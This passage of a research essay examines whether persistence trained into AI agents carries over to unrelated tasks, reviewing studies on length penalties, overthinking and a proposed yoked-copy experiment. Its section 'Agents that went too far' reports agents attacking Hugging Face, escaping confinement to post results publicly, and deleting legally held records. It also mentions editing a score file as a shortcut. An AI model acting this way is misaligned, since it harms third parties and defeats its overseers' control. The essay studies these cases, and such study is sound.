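A new task gains only the rise in the shared term *g*, because training has not changed the new task's own term *t*. If both terms learn at the same rate, each update changes *g* and the trained task's *t* equally, so after training on one task each has risen by 1. With *m* training tasks, *g* receives the updates from all of them and each *t* receives only its own, so *g* rises *m* times as much as any *t*. The rises in *g* and any one trained task's *t* must add up to 2, so *g* rises by 2 × *m* ÷ (*m* + 1).

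| Training tasks | Rise in *g* | Average steps on a new task | Chance of at least 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 19 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 26 | 70% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 31 | 74% |

More varied training produces more transfer, just as students wrote the longest essays after working on three kinds of hard problem. In an AI system, this happens because a change that helps on every training task accumulates in the shared term.

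The model assumes that a shared term exists, which is the point in question. If the network learned when to stop separately for each task, the agent would still take 5 steps on a new task after training on a thousand others. The result also depends on the equal learning rates. If the task-specific terms learned nine times as fast as *g*, then after three training tasks *g* would have risen by only 0.5, and the agent would take about 8 steps on a new task instead of 19. Some sharing seems likely because one network handles all the tasks, but a large network can also learn to treat tasks very differently.

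In the model, the agent is also equally likely to stop whether it has finished, got stuck or is close to an answer. A well-trained agent's chance of stopping should depend on which of these is true, and results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that training affects what agents do after errors more than their behavior in general. Error messages look similar across tasks, so a habit of continuing after them might spread to other tasks more easily than a habit of continuing at all times.

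Extra steps are not always useful work. He et al. found that models often reached the length limit by repeating themselves after their reasoning had stalled. Few people would call such a model industrious, even though it is likely to continue.

### What would keep persistence local

Cues can tie persistence to certain tasks, as the more demanding person did for the students who compared cartoons. Kleinman and colleagues deliberately created such a cue by adding a line to each mathematics problem, such as "Let's spend 50% effort". They rewarded a correct answer only if it was shorter than the stated percentage of 2.5 times the average length of correct answers to that problem. If correct answers averaged 1,000 tokens, an answer at 50% effort had to be under 1,250. Early in training the percentage made no difference, but later a higher percentage generally produced longer and more accurate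 answers, including on subjects outside mathematics.

*DeepSeek-V4* has three reasoning modes, trained with different length penalties. The response format indicates which mode to use, as does an added instruction in the most thorough mode. In the toy model, a cue like this adds a term to the log-odds that applies only when the cue is present. If training always rewards long work when a particular cue is present, most of the gain may go into that term, and the agent may be no more persistent without the cue.

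Developers also penalise length in general, mainly to save computation. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the simplest rule, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus a small penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8. A fixed penalty falls most heavily on hard problems, which need longer answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* therefore describes a penalty that compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same problem. At the strongest setting tested, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.27.

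*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) uses a length penalty that grows as the model solves a problem more reliably, and regularly switches it off so that the model can explore. This should teach the model to be brief on problems it finds easy and leave it free to persist on hard ones. Other rules are blunter. *DLER* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, cuts off long answers, and reports that its full method shortened output by more than 70% without losing accuracy. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives answers over its length limit a score of −1, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

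A length penalty discourages hopeless work only if it also applies to wrong answers. If every wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, an agent with no solution loses nothing by continuing, and any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. The net reward rule also penalizes failed work. At 0.0001 per token, another 2,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

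Training can also penalise length by accident. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that if the system restarts interrupted answers from scratch after a computer fault, short answers survive more often than long ones, and the model learns to write shorter ones. If each step had a 5% chance of interruption, for example, 77% of five-step attempts would survive but only 20% of 31-step attempts. To avoid this bias, DeepSeek's system saves each token and resumes where it stopped.

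Developers can also reward stopping directly. In *CaRT* (2025), an agent gathers information for a medical diagnosis and decides after each answer whether to ask another question or stop. A correct diagnosis earns less the later the agent stops, which teaches it to stop when it has enough information. If each extra step reduced the reward by 5%, a correct diagnosis would earn 77% of the full reward after 5 steps and 60% after 10.

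Admitting failure is a different skill, and rewarding only success does not teach it. Under *K2-Horizon*'s rule, an empty answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so an agent that gives up honestly does no better than one that guesses. If an honest admission scored 0.2 instead, and extra steps carried no penalty, the agent would do best to keep working only while its chance of success was above 20%. The developer would have to keep that reward small, or the agent would learn to give up on hard problems it could have solved.

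In the toy model, adding one task that rewards giving up nearly halves the number of steps the agent takes on a new task. If three long tasks each raise the log-odds of continuing by 2, and a fourth task, which rewards giving up, lowers them by 2, the shared term rises by (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The agent then takes about 10 steps on a new task, compared with 19 without the fourth task. It still takes about 31 steps on each of the three long tasks.

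## Whether persistence trained into AI systems on some tasks appears on others

A direct test would reward agents for finishing long or hard tasks of one kind, then measure how long they keep working on unrelated tasks. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies trained agents by imitation instead of reward, or measured something other than persistence.

### Agents that imitated longer attempts

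The study closest to a direct test is *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to copy a stronger model's attempts at command-line tasks. They used the same attempts in every version of the training, but cut them off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. On long tasks, an early cut-off left only the start of the stronger model's attempt, while a late one also included how it recovered from mistakes.

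Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The last two columns show successes out of eight on two of these tasks, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Cut-off (tokens) | Successful attempts, all tasks | Tasks solved at least once | Web-scraping task | Text-editor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 2 (6.9) | 4 (28.3) |
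| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 8 (7.4) | 5 (13.0) |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 3 (7.3) | 1 (18.8) |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 5 (9.3) | 3 (23.1) |

The longest training helped most on tasks where something had to go wrong before the agent could succeed. On one that involved repairing an old Fortran program, it raised successes from three in eight to seven in eight. But on the two tasks in the table, the same agent took more turns than the 8,000-token version and succeeded less often. In several failed attempts at the web-scraping task, it wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the program while trying to fix the formatting. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. The persistence that helped on hard tasks seems to have spread to tasks where it did harm.

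Their evidence for this is weak. They treat a difference of one or two successes on a single task as noise, and successes on the text-editor task fell only from five to three. The agent with the shortest training also took the most turns on that task, which their explanation does not predict. The average successful attempt did get longer between the last two versions, from 10.8 turns to 12.7, but this may be partly because the final version solved some tasks that need many turns. No reward was involved, and all the tasks used a command line, so any transfer was between similar tasks.

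### Longer answers to problems already solved

Studies of reward training have mostly measured how much a model writes. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tracked a model's answers to mathematics problems it had solved on every attempt before training. Under the usual credit rule, such problems should not drive any change in the model. Its answers to them still grew longer during training, as did its answers to easy problems outside the training set. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking, became more common on both easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on the hard ones.

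The toy model predicts this result if the tendency to continue has a part that all tasks share. Training on hard problems would then have raised that part, and with it the tendency to continue on easy problems. The credits stay at zero only while every attempt succeeds, so a few later failures on the easy problems may also have contributed. The experiment covered only mathematics, and a model that writes more is not necessarily more likely to continue after a setback.

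Some of the extra writing is useless. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) counted the checking words before and after the final answer first appeared in each response. Reward training made the model more accurate, but it increased checking both before and after that point. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, it can also strengthen the useless checking.

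Reward training does not always make answers longer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), researchers trained models on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. Answers became longer in science and mathematics, became shorter in programming, logic and questions about tables, and stayed about the same length in simulation tasks. The change in length also depends on the starting model. Wu and colleagues list a small model whose answers to a mathematics competition averaged 15,498 tokens before reward training and 9,430 after.

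The toy model can account for both directions, because training in it raises persistence only where successful attempts tend to be longer than failed ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which wrong answers were often longer than right ones. Part of that gap must arise because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. But where wrong answers are also longer among attempts at the same problem, rewarding success would teach a model to write less.

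The cross-domain experiment also offers slight evidence that these tendencies transfer between subjects. When researchers trained the model on logic alone, its logic answers steadily shortened. When they trained it on all six subjects together, its logic answers first lengthened and then shortened. Training on the other subjects apparently changed the length of the model's logic answers, at least for a while.

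### Questions that cannot be answered

Many developers now train models, called reasoning models, to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to the same survey, reasoning models wrote tens or even hundreds of times more than other models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested whether such models stop when no amount of work could help. They took school mathematics problems and removed a fact that the solution needs. One question, for example, asked how many metres a runner covers in a week of sprints without giving the length of a sprint. The right response is to point out the gap and stop. These are results for five of the models:

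| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, missing fact | Recognised the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| GPT-o1 (reasoning model) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The two Qwen models are the most informative pair because they share an origin and differ mainly in their later training. The one that had learned from a reasoning model wrote about ten times as much on the impossible problems and recognised the gap about half as often. Reasoning models often noted early that something was missing but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

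GPT-o1 wrote more on the impossible problems than on the complete ones, but it identified the missing information more often than GPT-4o did, so training a model to reason at length does not necessarily stop it from giving up when it should. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Comparisons between finished models cannot show which part of their training made the difference. Fan and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they trained a model on long answers to 50 formula questions. Its answers to word problems became longer too. The effect carried over from one type of question to another after very little training, though again through imitation and within mathematics.

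### Transfer beyond the training subject

Kleinman and colleagues trained effort settings into a model with about 40,000 mathematics problems. The settings also worked on graduate-level science questions, a law school admission test and a broad test of general knowledge. This is the clearest example of transfer to unrelated subjects.

However, only the response to a cue in the prompt carried over. A model that works longer when the prompt asks for 80% effort than when it asks for 40% is closer to the students who wrote longer essays for the person who had demanded more of them. It has not become more persistent overall.

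After this training, the models needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times fewer tokens to match their earlier accuracy on mathematics. The model also wrote much less on the other subjects, where brevity had not been rewarded. Compared with before training, its accuracy rose on the law test but fell on science and general knowledge. This resembles Eisenberger's prediction about rewards for easy work, which his before-and-after experiments did not support.

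The toy model and Eisenberger's essay experiments both suggest that the effects of varied training should spread further. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents in a simple grid world. An agent had to collect objects and combine them in the right order to make a goal object. The researchers varied the number of maps, objects or recipe structures in the first set of tasks, then switched the agents to a new set.

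Agents that had trained on little variety failed far more often after the switch, while those that had trained on a lot began the new set almost as successfully as they had finished the old one. The pattern also appeared when agents had to push objects around in a continuous space, where success dropped at the switch by about 95 percentage points after training on one task and by about 50 after training on 1,000.

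Over ten sets in a row, too much variety hindered learning. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set, agents reached a success rate of about 69% by the end of the first set and 94% by the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, they levelled off at about 81%. However, the high-variety agents' success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% while they practised only the later sets. Seth and colleagues suggest that training kept improving how agents handled what the sets had in common, at the expense of what was particular to each. When they gave the network a separate output layer for each set, the gain on earlier tasks disappeared, which fits the idea that transfer depends on parts of the network that all tasks use.

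The study did not measure persistence. The agents had no way to give up, and an attempt ended only when they succeeded, made a fatal mistake or ran out of time. The new tasks also came from the same family as the old ones. The study therefore supports the claim that variety helps skills carry over to new tasks, but leaves open whether persistence also carries over.

### Agents that went too far

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases, described by OpenAI in 2026, in which agents pursued a task well past the point where they should have stopped. In July, agents trying to solve a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the test's problems may have had no solution. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI told an agent to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission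 to a public website. The agent found a weakness in the system that confined it and made the public submission.

It is tempting to conclude that rewarding these agents for finishing long tasks had made them relentless in general. The cases cannot show this, because other explanations predict the same behaviour:

- *Ability.* An agent with no idea how to escape its confinement stops at the barrier, however persistent it is. A more capable agent with the same persistence gets through.
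- *Instructions.* Developers often tell agents to keep going. An OpenAI guide from 2025 recommends an instruction to continue until the user's request is "completely resolved".
- *An imitated character.* Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of hackers and engineers who refuse to give up. A prompt about breaking into a system may bring out that character without any help from reward.

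To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to test the same model, without its training on long tasks, in the same situation. Developers also report agents that went too far but seldom report those that stopped at a barrier.

Lee and colleagues measured how much instructions to persist can, on their own, increase rule-breaking by AI agents. They gave agents built on four models three tasks that were impossible without breaking a written rule. In one, an agent could shrink a store of records below a size limit only by deleting records under a legal hold. In some runs, the researchers added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished and a reminder to keep going, repeated up to six times if it tried to stop. Across the four models, agents broke a rule in 29.2% of runs without these additions and 58.3% with them. One commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1%.

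The models had the same training in both conditions, so the prompt alone caused the increase. Prompted persistence may not work like trained persistence, and the researchers do not claim that it does. Their comparison understates the effect of such prompts, because in every condition the software running the agents already instructed them to keep working.

The result contrasts with Eisenberger and Masterson's finding that students rewarded for hard work cheated less on nearly impossible anagrams. The students had been rewarded for honest success and nobody pressed them to finish, whereas the agents were ordered to finish. It is unknown which pattern would follow from rewarding an agent for long, honest work.

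Apparent persistence can also be habit. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task with a different one and checked whether it kept taking actions suited to the old task instead of the new one. Ordinary reward training made this more likely in all three environments they tested, and the trained agents' networks gave less weight to the words describing the task. Adding training that contrasted different tasks reduced the problem and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 4.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

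### Persistence that depends on the prompt or the tools

Reward-trained agents often fail to keep working, which suggests that their training has not given them a strong general readiness to do so. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of items in a software project, such as 100 files that met some condition. Each item was fairly easy to find, so success depended mainly on carrying on and keeping count. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items. At 100 items, they completed only three of nine in each condition. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not help.

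The researchers then changed the software around the model while leaving the model alone. One version refused to let an agent finish before it had found enough items. Another also kept a list of what the agent had submitted, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new pages. These are the shares of 36 tasks that agents completed with the researchers' own basic setup:

| Model | Basic setup | Early finishing blocked | Progress tracked as well |
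|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |

Blocking early finishes helped much less than tracking progress, so stopping too soon was only part of the problem. In the basic setup, 88% of the items GPT-4.1 mini submitted were duplicates. It would have looked persistent if judged only by the number of steps it took, but not if judged only by the tasks it completed. The tracking software also did some of the work, so the final column does not show what the models could do alone.

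Prompts can lower effort as well as raise it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), discouraging prompts reliably reduced models' effort and performance, while encouraging prompts had mixed effects that differed between models. The simulated user's manner also made a difference in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. With the same keep-going instructions, the three openly available models had a violation rate of 41.7% when the user asked agents to justify each action and 65.3% when the user expressed trust and told them to carry on.

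Persistence that varies with the setup could still come from a trained disposition, because people's industriousness also depends on the setting. But when a sentence in the prompt or a list of completed items can change the outcome this much, we can learn little about the underlying model by measuring an agent's persistence in a single setup.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could directly answer whether persistence carries over between tasks by using copies of a single language model, because the copies start out identical, unlike rats or students. Schulz (2026) has already adapted the yoked control to such copies in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*.

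In that study, pairs of copies of a small model played a game that required two answers, each A or B. One copy was usually rewarded for answering B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new game, and in all eight pairs the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster. In another experiment, both copies trained on identical answers that Schulz had written in advance, and only the link between answers and rewards differed. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers again learned faster in all 16 pairs.

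Schulz measured the speed of learning, not persistence, but the result matters for designing persistence experiments. Breaking the link between action and reward changes a model in ways unrelated to effort, so a low-effort group should not receive random rewards, which was the weakness of Clay's control groups. Both groups should earn their rewards and differ only in how much work each reward requires.

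One copy in each pair would train on tasks that take about 40 steps, and the other on tasks that take about four. The length should come from the tasks themselves. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of directly encouraging longer answers. The answers got longer, but performance suffered in every version except one, which encouraged particular reasoning steps instead of length.

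Models usually fail more often on long tasks, so the two groups of copies should train on tasks with similar success rates. If one copy solves a long task in two of four attempts, its partner would get a short task that it also solves in about two of four, such as finding an obscure one-line error in a program. A success would then earn the same credit for either copy. Long attempts also contain more decisions, so a further comparison should equalise the total number of steps instead of the number of attempts. A third group of copies, with no further training, would serve as a baseline.

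**Variety.** Some pairs would train only on programming. Others would make the same total number of attempts, divided among programming, web research and spreadsheets. Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt similarly varied the tasks they gave students.

The researchers would then stop all training and give every copy tasks from a field that none had trained on, such as checking contracts for contradictions. The tools and wording should also be new, and the prompts should not tell the copies to keep going. Repeating some tests in the training format would show how much the effect depends on familiar cues.

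A copy might work longer because it has better ideas about what to try, not because it is more persistent. To reduce this problem, the researchers could place all the copies in the same half-finished attempt and measure the probability that each one stops there. They would still need to run full attempts to see whether the extra work was useful.

**Stopping when stopping is right.** Half the test tasks should be solvable with more work, and half should be impossible, with a clear sign of this somewhere in the material. The two halves together distinguish outcomes that would look the same on solvable tasks alone:

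| Copies trained on long tasks, compared with their partners | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Continue more on solvable and impossible tasks | A general readiness to continue |
| Continue more on solvable tasks only | Better judgement of when more work will pay |
| Continue more only in the training format | Persistence tied to cues |
| No difference on any unrelated task | Persistence confined to the training tasks |

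Only the top row would closely resemble learned industriousness, and even there the theory would not require a copy to keep working once it had recognised that a task was impossible. Some of the impossible tasks should also offer a forbidden shortcut, such as editing the file that records the score. If rewarding long work affects agents as Eisenberger and Masterson found it affected students, the copies trained on long tasks should take the shortcut less often. They should take it more often if rewarding long work acts like the instructions in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

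The researchers should count each pair of copies as one observation, as Schulz did. Two copies can end up different because of chance events in training, and testing the same pair thousands of times would only measure that difference more precisely. With eight pairs, a difference in the same direction in every pair would arise by chance about once in 128 experiments.
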